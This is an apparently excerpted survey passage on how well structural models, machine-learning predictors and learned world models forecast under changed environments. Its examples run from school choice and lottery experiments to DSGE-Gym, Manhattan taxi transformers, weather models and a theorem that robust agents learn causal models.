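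An earlier study by Kehoe, Clemente Polo and Ferran Sancho resembles the Boston case. Their model of Spain's entry into the European Community in 1986 included the tax change, but its predicted price changes across industries had a correlation of about −0.08 with the actual ones. When they added that year's fall in oil prices and poor harvest, the correlation rose to 0.94. The model had the right mechanisms but lacked two inputs that nobody could reasonably have forecast.

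### The dispute over credibility

In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that economics had become more credible because researchers had turned to randomised trials and natural experiments, in which chance or an administrative rule decides who is affected by a policy. They criticised economists who simulate mergers for offering little evidence that their forecasts are accurate, and wrote that supporters of merger simulation "seem to favor it as a matter of principle".

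Distrust of non-experimental methods goes back further. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a randomised trial of a job training programme, replaced its control group with people from national surveys, and applied the standard statistical corrections. According to Todd and Wolpin's survey, the corrections gave a wide range of answers, most of them far from the trial's result. However, LaLonde was testing estimates of an existing programme's effects, which is a different task from forecasting the effects of a new one.

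Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston replied that an authority has to judge a merger before it happens. Past mergers are a guide only as far as the new one resembles them, and a model is a way to work out what the differences imply. Michael Keane argued that experimental work also rests on assumptions, which are often unstated. James Heckman wanted researchers to start with the policy question and then work out what they need to know to answer it, in the spirit of Marschak's maxim.

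These replies correctly point out that researchers can't predict the effect of doubling a subsidy from a trial of the original amount without assuming something about how families respond. But they don't provide the evidence of accuracy that Angrist and Pischke asked for. Calling structure the only way to forecast an untried policy is also an exaggeration. In Boston, Pathak and Shi saw no obvious way to forecast outcomes from past changes in the lists of schools, since the lists had changed little since 1988. But the rule of thumb didn't need such data, and for K2 it did about as well as the structural model in the forecast that the city would have had to use.

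In their survey, Todd and Wolpin argue for combining randomised trials with structural models. Trials are expensive, so most test only one version of a programme, and a structural model can then predict the effects of other versions. Researchers can also test the model by fitting it without the treatment group, as in the PROGRESA study, and comparing its forecasts with that group's outcomes. Because a lottery decided who was in which group, hidden differences between the groups cannot explain a failed forecast, so the model must be wrong.

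Alternatively, the researcher can estimate the model on both groups, and sometimes has to. For example, if people feel ashamed to accept welfare, the researcher cannot estimate how strong that feeling is using only data from a place without welfare. But a treatment group used to estimate the model can no longer provide an independent test of it. Todd and Wolpin suggest testing the model on the held-back group first, then re-estimating it on everyone.

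### Which checks get published

A researcher who tries several models and reports the one that fits will appear to have a good forecasting method. Holding back data reduces this problem only if the researcher doesn't look at it. Other economists had already estimated PROGRESA's effects when Todd and Wolpin presented their model, so readers have to trust that the known results did not influence its design. Pathak and Shi, by contrast, published their forecasts before the outcome existed. They also predicted in advance that the logit model would consistently beat the rule of thumb, and then reported that it had not.

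Publishing forecasts in advance does not help if whole studies go unreported. If half of all structural forecasts are accurate, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in five, then 83% of the published checks will be successes. Nobody knows the true proportions, but the results may be related to who did the checking. McFadden, Todd and Wolpin, and Kehoe in the Spanish case tested models they had built themselves and reported good results. The worst failures, in the airline and NAFTA cases, came from economists testing standard methods or other people's models. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, and the Boston study is an exception. Pathak and Shi knew of no other study since BART that had published a choice model's forecasts before a reform and then checked them against the outcome.

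## Structured and black-box predictors on new populations

Economists rarely forecast the effects of a reform, and each reform tests a model only once. Researchers can test a model without a reform by fitting it to one group of people and using it to predict the behaviour of another. Public datasets allow thousands of such tests.

Machine learning often predicts better than classic economic models when the population stays the same. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) cites studies in which algorithms did so for bargaining outcomes, risky choices, and people's future jobs and wages. These studies don't establish that the algorithms would also predict better for a different population.

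### Forty-four groups of people

Wu (2026) tests this with Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei and Annie Liang in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, a chapter of *Computational Methods in Economics*. Their data come from experiments in which subjects stated the certainty equivalent of a lottery, meaning the sure amount they considered just as good. For example, a lottery might pay $10 or nothing with equal chances. The data cover 44 groups of subjects from 14 published papers. One paper supplied 30 of the groups, each from a different country.

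They compared two economic models with two black-box algorithms. Expected utility theory has one parameter here, for how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. Cumulative prospect theory also lets people misjudge probabilities. If a lottery pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, its value is

w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂), where w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The function v is z^α for gains and −(−z)^β for losses, where α and β are two of the model's four parameters. The black-box models were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts mainly from the answers to similar lotteries. Both received the prizes and the probability, but no theory of how people choose.

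Within a group, each algorithm had smaller errors than the economic models in 38 of the 44 cases, but the margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

To measure how well a model travels, Wu and the coauthors fitted it to one group and calculated its transfer error, the typical size of its errors in another group. With 44 groups there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 such pairs. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their errors then serves as a forecast interval for the error in a group nobody has studied yet. It contains 90% of the known errors, but the guarantee for a new group is a little weaker:

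probability that the interval contains the new error ≥ (2τ − 1) × (n − r)/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of groups, r is the number used to fit the model, and τ is the upper percentile. The result is 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%. The guarantee assumes that the new group comes from the same population of groups as the others, so nothing known in advance distinguishes it from them.

| Model | Transfer error, 5th to 95th percentile | Transfer error divided by the error after refitting to the new group |
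|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.6 to $16.4 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Prospect theory | $2.5 to $16.0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Random forest | $2.7 to $31.4 | 1.0 to 6.4 |
| Kernel regression | $2.8 to $33.6 | 1.0 to 5.3 |

The models' errors hardly differed at the lower end, but at the upper end the black boxes' errors were about twice as large. The random forest was more accurate than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs. When it was less accurate, its error could be more than 30 times as large, whereas prospect theory's error was rarely much larger than the random forest's.

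The result held when the researchers treated each of the 14 papers as one group, which matters because 30 of the 44 groups came from the same paper. It also held when they allowed the new group to differ systematically from the old ones. For any limit on that difference, the worst-case upper bound was no higher for prospect theory than for the random forest. The gap narrowed when the models were trained on three groups instead of one.

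### New lotteries or new people

Overfitting to the group they learned from does not seem to be the main reason the black boxes did badly. The black boxes are flexible, but so is prospect theory, which with four parameters can approximate most ways of valuing these lotteries. The 30 countries provide a better test, because subjects there valued almost exactly the same lotteries. If overfitting were the main problem, the black boxes should have done badly there too, but the forecast intervals for the four models were indistinguishable.

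Wu and coauthors then divided the same data differently. They took the 24 lotteries common to all 30 countries, fitted each model to the answers about one lottery from people in every country, and used it to predict the answers about another. The economic models' advantage was larger than in the original comparison.

The chapter illustrates the reason with an example. Suppose the only observation is that people place a value of $3 on a lottery that pays $10 or nothing. A decision tree trained on it predicts $3. Expected utility fits the same observation if the value of money is proportional to z^0.58. The next lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The tree still predicts $3, whereas expected utility predicts just under $11.

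So the economic models transferred better to new questions, but not to new people. This fits the earlier distinction between known variables that take new values and mechanisms that change. A theory of choice relates one lottery to another, so it can extrapolate to prizes outside the data. But if people in another country are more cautious, its parameters are wrong there, and so are the random forest's stored answers. The random forest did worst when trained on one of three groups whose lotteries all had the same two prizes. A simple rule fitted to the results estimates its error at about 5.5 times prospect theory's in those cases, and 1.4 times in the rest.

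Wu also cites a 2019 study by Gechter and coauthors in which structural models gave better recommendations than black-box models for cash transfer programmes in new places.

Tabular foundation models, which are networks trained on other tables before being applied to the one they have to predict, now outperform random forests on such data. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that the number of columns in a training table was by far the best predictor of how useful it was for other tasks, ahead of the number of rows. That is consistent with the lottery results, in which a narrow range of training questions did the most damage. Researchers can also add theory to a network through its training data. Much like Chib and Tan's transformers, the network in *Teaching Economics to the Machines* learned first from data simulated with a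 structural model and then from real option prices. It priced options substantially better than either the structural model or a purely data-driven one.

### Searching for relations that hold everywhere

Economists chose their lottery models from theory. In machine learning, several groups have tried to find the transferable part of a relation from data, by looking for what stays the same across environments. Suppose someone wants to estimate delays at a bridge from the weather and from complaints that drivers post online:

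Y = R + u

S = Y + v

Y is the delay in minutes, R is the delay that the day's rain causes on average, and S is the number of complaints. Each is measured relative to the city's average. R, u and v are independent, each with a standard deviation of 10.

The best estimate of the delay from rain (R) and complaints (S) is 0.5R + 0.5S, with a typical error of 7.1 minutes, compared with 10 minutes from rain alone. In a second city, where drivers post two complaints per minute of delay, the best estimate is 0.2R + 0.4S. The best estimate from rain alone is R in both cities, because rain is a cause of the delay and complaints are an effect.

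In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. For every possible set of input variables, it tests whether the distribution of the outcome, given those variables, is the same in all environments. It returns the variables that belong to every set that passed. Suppose the second city also has more variable weather. With enough data, only the set containing rain alone will pass. The empty set fails because delays vary more in the second city, and the sets with complaints fail because drivers there complain more.

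With a chosen probability such as 95%, every variable the procedure returns is a direct cause of the outcome. This guarantee requires that the mechanism behind the outcome is the same in all environments and that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and the inputs. The procedure may still miss causes. If the weather were equally variable in both cities, the empty set would pass too, and the procedure would return nothing.

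Image recognition needs a different method, because a single pixel doesn't cause anything. Martin Arjovsky and three coauthors proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019. A network computes features Φ from the raw input, and a predictor w turns them into an answer. Training looks for

the Φ and w with the lowest total error over all training environments, such that w is the best predictor from Φ in each of them

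In the bridge example, Φ could pass on the rain but not the complaints, because no single way of using complaints is best in both cities. Arjovsky and coauthors proved that a solution also works in unseen environments if the relations are linear and the training environments are numerous and varied enough. They did not prove this for deep networks, and in practice they replaced the strict condition with a penalty.

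*Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) explains that a predictor based on an outcome's direct causes stays correct under any intervention on the inputs, whereas one that also uses the outcome's symptoms fails once something other than the outcome changes them. This assumes that the data include all the direct causes.

### Disappointing benchmarks

In 2020 two of Arjovsky's coauthors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, published DomainBed, a benchmark that compares methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. The baseline, empirical risk minimisation, pools all the training data and minimises the average error. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network and tuning effort, none beat the baseline by more than about one percentage point on average.

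*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) similarly reports that most methods performed about as well as the baseline on another benchmark, WILDS, though its own causally motivated method did better on almost all of the datasets.

In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt studied tabular data, where it is easier to say which inputs are causes. For each of 16 prediction tasks, they sorted the inputs into causes, arguable causes, effects of the outcome, and others. They then trained models on the causes alone, on the causes and arguable causes, and on all the inputs. According to *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), the models trained on all the inputs did better both in the environments they were trained on and in new ones. This is strong evidence against choosing only causal inputs as a general way to improve accuracy, because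 the result did not depend on one unusual dataset.

### When complaints are worth using

The bridge example shows that these benchmarks are consistent with the theory. Suppose an analyst fits three predictors in the first city and uses them in a new one without refitting. For the last predictor, the analyst mistook complaints for a cause and left out rain. The table gives each predictor's typical error in minutes.

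| The new city | Rain only | Rain and complaints | Complaints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 10.0 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Drivers complain half as much | 10.0 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Complaints have nothing to do with delays | 10.0 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| Drivers complain four times as much | 10.0 | 18.7 | 24.5 |
| Rain causes twice as much delay | 14.1 | 8.7 | 10.0 |

When only the drivers' habits change, the causal predictor's error stays at 10 minutes. If those habits could change in any way, no other predictor has a lower worst-case error. But complaints are worth using as long as drivers in the new city post between 0.38 and 2.62 of them per minute of delay. Someone who tests the predictors in ten fairly similar cities will therefore probably conclude that causes don't matter. Rain is still the better choice for anyone who expects sabotage or a new complaints app.

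Non-causal relations can be very stable. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that when one variable causes both an input and the outcome through fixed biological mechanisms, the input may predict the outcome just as well in a different population. Benchmark results therefore depend on which environments the benchmarks' creators collected. Neighbouring American states or hospitals may differ much less than the theory allows for.

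In the last row of the table, the mechanism behind the delay has changed, perhaps because the new city has bad drains. The causal predictor does worst here. Complaints help because they depend on the actual delay, whatever caused it. Reddy and colleagues think something similar explains Nastl and Hardt's results. They say that real datasets leave out variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome, and that these hidden variables differ between environments. The relation between the recorded causes and the outcome then changes, which breaks the main condition of both invariance methods.

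Reddy and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data in which the outcome rises with an input in every environment, but falls with it when the environments are pooled. Both a regression on the pooled data and invariant risk minimisation got the direction wrong. Adding summary statistics of the input for each environment corrected the direction, and adding a variable related to the hidden one made the predictions more accurate. They also prove that under such shifts a good predictor has to learn relations specific to each environment. This convincingly explains how extra inputs can help, but mild shifts would produce the same ranking, and both explanations may apply to the 16 tasks.

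Analysts can also pick the wrong causes, as the one who relied on complaints did. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) used six real datasets to test an algorithm that searches for invariant inputs, and checked its choices against Nastl and Hardt's lists of causes. On four of the six datasets, the algorithm found more of the listed causes than a version without the invariance test. It also found more than random selection would have on four of the six. The lists rest on human judgement, so even a perfect algorithm might not match them.

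Predictors based on causes have done better where researchers could check the causes by experiment. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested ways to predict whether a language model would answer correctly. Many signals inside the network predicted this on familiar kinds of input, but very few still did on unfamiliar kinds, and those few were the ones that had a causal effect on the model's answers. A method that simulates the effect of changing such signals gave the best predictions on 8 of 10 unfamiliar tasks. Researchers can change a signal inside a network and observe the effect on the answer, but they can't run that kind of experiment on the entries in a census table.

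## World models tested in changed environments

In a simulation, researchers can change one rule, run the environment thousands of times and compare every prediction with the right answer. Several groups have tested world models this way, but they changed very different things, such as a government's spending rule, the size of economic shocks, a taxi's route or the layout of a game. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists fragmented evaluation among the field's persistent problems.

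### A new spending rule

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, introduced DSGE-Gym, a benchmark made from eight simulated economies. Each is a DSGE model, so its households and firms plan ahead and adjust to policy. The simplest has 11 variables, including consumption, wages and capital, and two kinds of random shock, to productivity and to government spending. The government follows the rule

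log g(t) = (1 − ρ) × log ḡ + ρ × log g(t−1) + 0.01 × shock

Here g is government spending, ḡ is its normal level, and ρ is the share of any departure from normal that remains a quarter later. The new policy raises ḡ from 0.20, or about 20% of output, to 0.25, and ρ from 0.90 to 0.97.

Xu trained several models on 5,000 simulated quarters under the old policy. Each model receives the current value of every variable and the next quarter's shocks, and predicts every variable for the next quarter. Because the shocks are included in the input, chance contributes almost nothing to the errors. Xu measured each variable's error in units of its standard deviation under the old policy. On new quarters under that policy, the typical error was between 0.004 and 0.08.

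Two tests took the models outside this regime. One kept the policy but made the shocks five times their usual size, and the other introduced the new spending rule. Xu then repeated both tests after wider training that also included 5,000 quarters. Of these, 3,000 had shocks one to five times the usual size, and 2,000 came from four different policy regimes.

| Model | Large shocks, old-policy training | Large shocks, wide training | New policy, old-policy training | New policy, wide training |
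|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Plain neural network | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 3.44 | 1.40 | 2.78 | 0.11 |
| Transformer | 3.82 | 1.50 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| NextLat | 3.31 | 2.00 | 2.39 | 0.28 |

The last three models take the previous eight quarters as input. An LSTM is an older type of network for sequences, and NextLat is a transformer also trained to predict its own next internal state.

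The new policy raises the normal level of the logarithm of spending by 0.223. That is almost ten standard deviations under the old rule, where the standard deviation is 0.01/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.023. Even a model that had learned the old rule perfectly would expect spending to move a tenth of the way back towards 0.20 each quarter, when on average it now stays at 0.25. This alone puts its spending forecast off by about one standard deviation.

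The Lucas critique explains this part of the failure, because the model is using a rule that no longer exists. But the linear regression had no more information about the new rule than the transformer did, and its average error was less than a quarter as large. Most of the transformer's error therefore came from extrapolating badly to values outside its training data. The transformer did even worse in the test with large shocks, where the policy had not changed, which supports this explanation.

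### Structure as a source of training data

Wide training cut the transformer's error under the new policy by about 90% and the linear model's by 97%, but it sacrificed some accuracy in ordinary quarters. Xu concludes that a structural model is most useful for generating data to train a network on situations that history doesn't contain.

Xu acknowledges that the four regimes in the wide training included the exact policy used in the test, so the networks did not have to extrapolate to a new regime. Xu has not yet repeated the test with that policy left out of the wide training. Xu also has not compared the DSGE data with equally varied data from a source without economic structure, such as a set of VARs. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from structure and how much from variety.

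Xu also tested a rougher structural model, which replaced the economy's curved equations with straight-line approximations that are accurate near the economy's normal state. With large shocks, its error was about 0.80, compared with about 0.37 for the plain network. Xu attributes this to the curvature that the approximation leaves out, which matters far from the normal state. That can't be the whole explanation, because the linear regression also uses straight lines and had an error of only 0.25 in the same test. Still, the result shows that a model derived from the right theory can have a larger error than a network with no theory.

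Xu also penalised the plain network for breaking rules that hold within a quarter, such as the rule that consumption, investment and government spending add up to output, but this didn't help. The network already satisfied these rules on familiar data, and the rules don't describe how people weigh the present against the future.

In the other small economies, how much worse the transformer performed depended on which states the economy reached under the new policy. The table gives the transformer's error under each new policy.

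| New policy | Old-policy training | Wide training |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank responds more strongly to inflation and output | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Taxes respond more strongly to debt and spending | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Central banks in two countries respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Higher unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| A carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |

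The first three policies stabilise the economy, so it stays within the range of states in the transformer's training data. The last three move it outside that range. Cheaper entry, for example, raises the number of firms from 8.7 to 12.4 in the model's units. Rudebusch gave a similar explanation for the stability of old VARs. He found that actual changes in US monetary policy should have changed their coefficients only slightly.

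Wide training can also make a network less accurate. In a 230-variable model from the European Central Bank, it raised the transformer's error under a new monetary policy from 0.16 to 0.25. Xu thinks the network was too small to learn so many variables over such a wide range.

All these figures are for forecasts one quarter ahead. An agent that plans several steps ahead has to feed each prediction into the next, so small errors can grow. DSGE-Gym includes tests of longer forecasts and of planning, but Xu has not reported results for them.

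### A transformer in a New Keynesian economy

An earlier experiment seemed more favourable to networks. In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas (2025) simulated many versions of a New Keynesian model, a DSGE model in which prices adjust slowly and the central bank sets the interest rate. They trained a transformer on these simulations and tested it on a version with parameters it had not seen.

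The transformer's forecasts of output, inflation and the interest rate stayed close to the true values for 50 periods, though they slightly underestimated the largest swings. A linear model based on past values had a mean squared error about ten times as large, so its typical error was about three times as large.

Gupta and Imas also tested how well the transformer predicted the effects of a single shock, such as a surprise change in the interest rate. It usually got the direction right at first and the rough size right in the long run. In between, its predictions swung back and forth too much and sometimes had the wrong sign. A central bank that relied on them might think a rate rise had already stopped working and raise rates again.

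The comparison with the linear model was also unfair because only the transformer received the economy's parameters and shocks as inputs. The economics newsletter whymacro (2025) explained that those inputs determine everything that happens in a DSGE model, so the transformer only had to learn how to solve the model. Real forecasters don't have this information. The test parameters also came from the same range as the training parameters. When Apoorva Lal tried parameters further outside that range, the forecasts got worse.

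In response, Gupta and Imas reran the experiment with a transformer that saw only the outcomes. It was much more accurate than a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden variables from a series of observations. But according to whymacro, the filter's lower accuracy was to be expected because it had only one history to learn from. Gupta and Imas acknowledge that their experiment cannot show what would happen if the relationships between the variables changed.

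Xu's experiment and the one by Gupta and Imas each used a structural model to generate the test data. An exact copy of that model would have made perfect predictions, so neither experiment tested misspecification, a mismatch between a model's assumed structure and the true mechanisms. Misspecification is a serious risk in real economies. French households spent far more of a one-off payment than the standard theory predicts, so a network trained on simulated households that follow the theory would learn the wrong response. Xu warns that simulated data can be "confidently wrong" if the real economy differs from the model.

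Chib and Tan also trained transformers mostly on simulated data, in their case from DSGE models of the economy. The transformers gave a high probability to extreme deflation when US inflation was about to surge, though it is unclear whether the simulated data caused the error.

### Taxi rides with detours

A street map is a simpler environment than an economy because it has no people who change their plans in response to a forecast. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east". The training data did not include a map. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes after random changes to the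 street lengths, and one on random wandering.

By the usual tests, all three transformers had learned the city's layout. Nearly every turn they generated was possible, and 97% of the first transformer's routes were the shortest available.

Vafa and colleagues doubt that legal moves are strong evidence of a world model. In their example, two players drop discs into the seven columns of a board like Connect 4's, but with 1,000 rows, until it is full. A player who chooses columns at random without looking at the board will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

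Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different roads and have the same destination, both can take the same onward routes. A model that has learned the map should treat them alike. The transformer trained on shortest routes passed this test in 10% of cases, and the one trained on random wandering passed in 50%. When they drew the map implied by the second model's routes, it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

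To test whether this mattered, the researchers added detours. They randomly replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones, without closing any streets. The model then had to continue from wherever the taxi was.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

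The figures show the share of routes that remained possible when each detour took the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. The shortest-route data contain about 40 turns per ride, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn means that roughly a third of rides have at least one. The share of possible routes also fell by a third, so a single detour was apparently enough to make the route impossible on almost any ride.

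The test changed the places from which the model had to find its way, but not the streets. The data used to train the transformer on shortest routes rarely included a taxi off the shortest route, while the data from random wandering consisted mostly of such cases. As in Xu's economies, the variety of the training data made a very large difference.

### An accurate map that the model misuses

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) challenges the conclusion, suggested by the strange street map, that even the better transformer did not know Manhattan. The researchers could read off the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal signals with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. For 99.4% of intersections, the signal also identified exactly which turns were legal there.

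These signals controlled what the transformer did. In one experiment, a taxi was one turn from its destination, and Beckmann and colleagues changed the transformer's internal representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection, also one turn away. For 94% of the intersections they could test this way, the transformer usually chose the turn that would have been right from the false position.

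The transformer fails when it loses track of where the taxi is. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so a weak signal for the true position can be overridden by the signal for another. This rarely matters in familiar conditions, partly because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so confusing them still produces a legal turn. But detours can leave a taxi far from its destination after 60 or more turns, which hardly ever happens in the training data. In that situation the position signal weakens, and the transformer may choose a turn that is legal elsewhere in Manhattan but not where the taxi is.

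When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the severe detour test, the transformer tried an impossible turn on 25.6% of rides and reached its destination on 63.1%. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every turn raised the success rate to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, although the stronger signal eliminated only about a quarter of the failures. A smaller transformer reached its destination on 77.5% of rides, even though its internal map was no better, because it lost its position less often.

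The original conclusion still holds for the two transformers trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off the current intersection for only 12.7% of intersections in one model and 17.1% in the other, and these models almost never completed the detour test.

The random-wandering transformer is the more difficult case for the argument about predictable agents. Its map stayed accurate after the shift, as the argument's first step requires. The second step requires the transformer to act on the right part of that map, and it did not always do so. An inspector with a perfect copy of the map would have wrongly ruled out the impossible turns the transformer took. Predicting those turns would have required knowing how the network keeps track of its position and when that fails.

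### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well without having learned the mechanism behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems learned to predict the positions of planets. In systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the transformer had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the force, then searched for a formula that matched its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left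 out distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

Gravity stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested the network on a new task, not in a changed environment. The result shows that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without learning a law it can apply to other tasks.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the transformer received its data. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training so the network learned to recover from its own small errors.

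The number of past positions then determined what the network learned. With 100 positions, its internal signals encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's account. With only the last two, they encoded the gravitational force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). Two positions are enough in Newton's theory because they give the planet's location and velocity.

The network that had learned ellipses predicted better, since a long record averages out noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network that had learned forces would do better in situations unlike the training data, but they did not test this. Which network does better should depend on the change. If a passing body knocks the planet off course, the force network needs only two new observations to start again, while the ellipse network still has dozens of positions from the old orbit in its input. But if the sun's mass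 changed, the force network would calculate the wrong force, because the sun had the same mass in all the training data.

### Rules about objects and rules in code

Other researchers give the model more of its structure in advance. *Schema Networks* (2017) describes a system that learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and uses them to plan. The system receives a list of the objects, so it does not have to find them in an image. The comparison system, A3C, learns by trial and error which action to take and has no model of the game to plan with.

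Schema Networks and A3C both learned a version of Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. They then played altered versions without further training. One version added a wall in the middle, and another moved the target to random places. Schema Networks scored higher in every version, even though it had trained on half as many frames and its scores were averaged over all five training attempts, while A3C's were averaged over only its best two.

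This is a clear success for an explicit world model. A planner with the right rules can work out what to do in a new layout, whereas A3C had learned actions that suited the old one. But the altered games kept the same physics, with the ball still bouncing and breaking the bricks it hit, so the experiment did not test what happens when a rule changes.

Large language models can now write such rules as computer programs. In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model turn a game's written rules and some example play into Python code that lists the legal moves and calculates their effects. A search program then used the code to choose moves. The researchers tested this system on ten games, including four they had invented so that no model could have seen them before. It matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten.

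A changed rule in such code is easy to replace, like the separate toll equation in the delivery robot's model. But the system received written rules for each game, so the experiment did not test whether it could discover an unannounced change.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting tests world models outside simulations, on a system whose structure scientists know unusually well. Traditional models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. These equations still hold on a day hotter than any on record, although the models also need fitted approximations for small-scale processes such as clouds. Learned models, trained on decades of past weather, predict the next state of the atmosphere. By 2023, several had beaten the best traditional model on standard measures of accuracy.

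In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and three coauthors compared traditional and learned weather models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The traditional model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had smaller errors at nearly every forecast length than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three leading learned models of 2022 and 2023. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their temperature errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. The models' ranking on ordinary days was a poor guide to their ranking on record-breaking days. Later learned models may have narrowed the gap.

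In another 2025 experiment, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, with and without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 in the training data, then tested them on category 5 storms. The version trained without any of these cyclones forecast ordinary weather as well as the version trained with them, but could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. A version trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin still had some success with category 5 storms there, because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

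## Whether agents that cope with shifts need a causal model

Some of the networks in these tests coped with a changed environment without being given a structural model. They may have learned enough of the structure on their own. If every agent that copes with shifts has to learn this structure, there is little point in asking whether such an agent is structural or merely follows correlations.

The idea that a good controller must contain a model of the system it controls goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often read as proving it. They proved much less, since even a controller that always takes the same action can count as a model. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a stronger result in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

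Their agent makes a single decision. It may first observe some variables in its environment. Its utility depends on its action and the environment, but the action does not change the environment, much as a doctor's diagnosis does not change which disease the patient has.

Someone then shifts the environment by what Richens and Everitt call local interventions. Each one changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing its value, adding 3 to it, or swapping yes and no. The shift can also be a mixture, in which chance decides which intervention takes place. The agent learns what the shift is but cannot practise in the new environment. It has to satisfy a regret bound under every such shift σ:

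agent's expected utility under σ ≥ best possible expected utility under σ − δ

If δ is zero, the agent's choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility, including those it never observes. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to δ. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out choices with low regret. The theorem assumes that no single way of choosing is best in every environment, and it has exceptions that depend on coincidences. For example, if wind changes how much crossing times vary but not their average, a robot that optimises only the average will never respond to wind.

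### Finding where the robot switches

Suppose the delivery robot chooses between the bridge and a longer road without seeing the weather or the traffic. The bridge takes 20 minutes, or 50 in a jam, and the road always takes 30. The robot's goal is the shortest average trip. An inspector knows all this, but not how often jams occur or whether rain causes them.

The inspector tells the robot that it will certainly rain, and that there is a chance c of a police checkpoint, which always jams the bridge. The robot names its route, and the inspector repeats the question with other values of c. The robot takes the bridge when c is 0 and the road when c is 1, so it must switch somewhere in between. The routes are equally fast on average when the probability of a jam is 1/3, because 20 + 30 × 1/3 = 30. If p is the probability of a jam on a rainy day without a checkpoint, the robot switches when

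c + (1 − c) × p = 1/3

If it switches at c = 1/6, p must be 0.2. The inspector then asks about dry days. If the robot switches at c = 1/4, the probability of a jam on a dry day is 1/9, or about 11%. The robot's choices therefore imply that rain causes jams. If rain and jams merely tended to come in the same season, making it rain would not affect the traffic, and the robot would switch at the same point both times.

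The inspector can also find out how often it rains. When nobody interferes with the weather, the robot switches at about c = 0.22, which means that jams occur on 14.7% of days. Since jams occur on 20% of rainy days and 11% of dry days, it must rain on about 40% of days. The general proof works the same way, starting with the variables that directly affect utility, then moving to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

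The switching points give a less precise estimate of the probability of a jam if the robot sometimes picks the slower route. The last two columns of the table show which probabilities are consistent with the same switching points if the robot's choices can take up to one or two minutes longer, on average, than the best choices.

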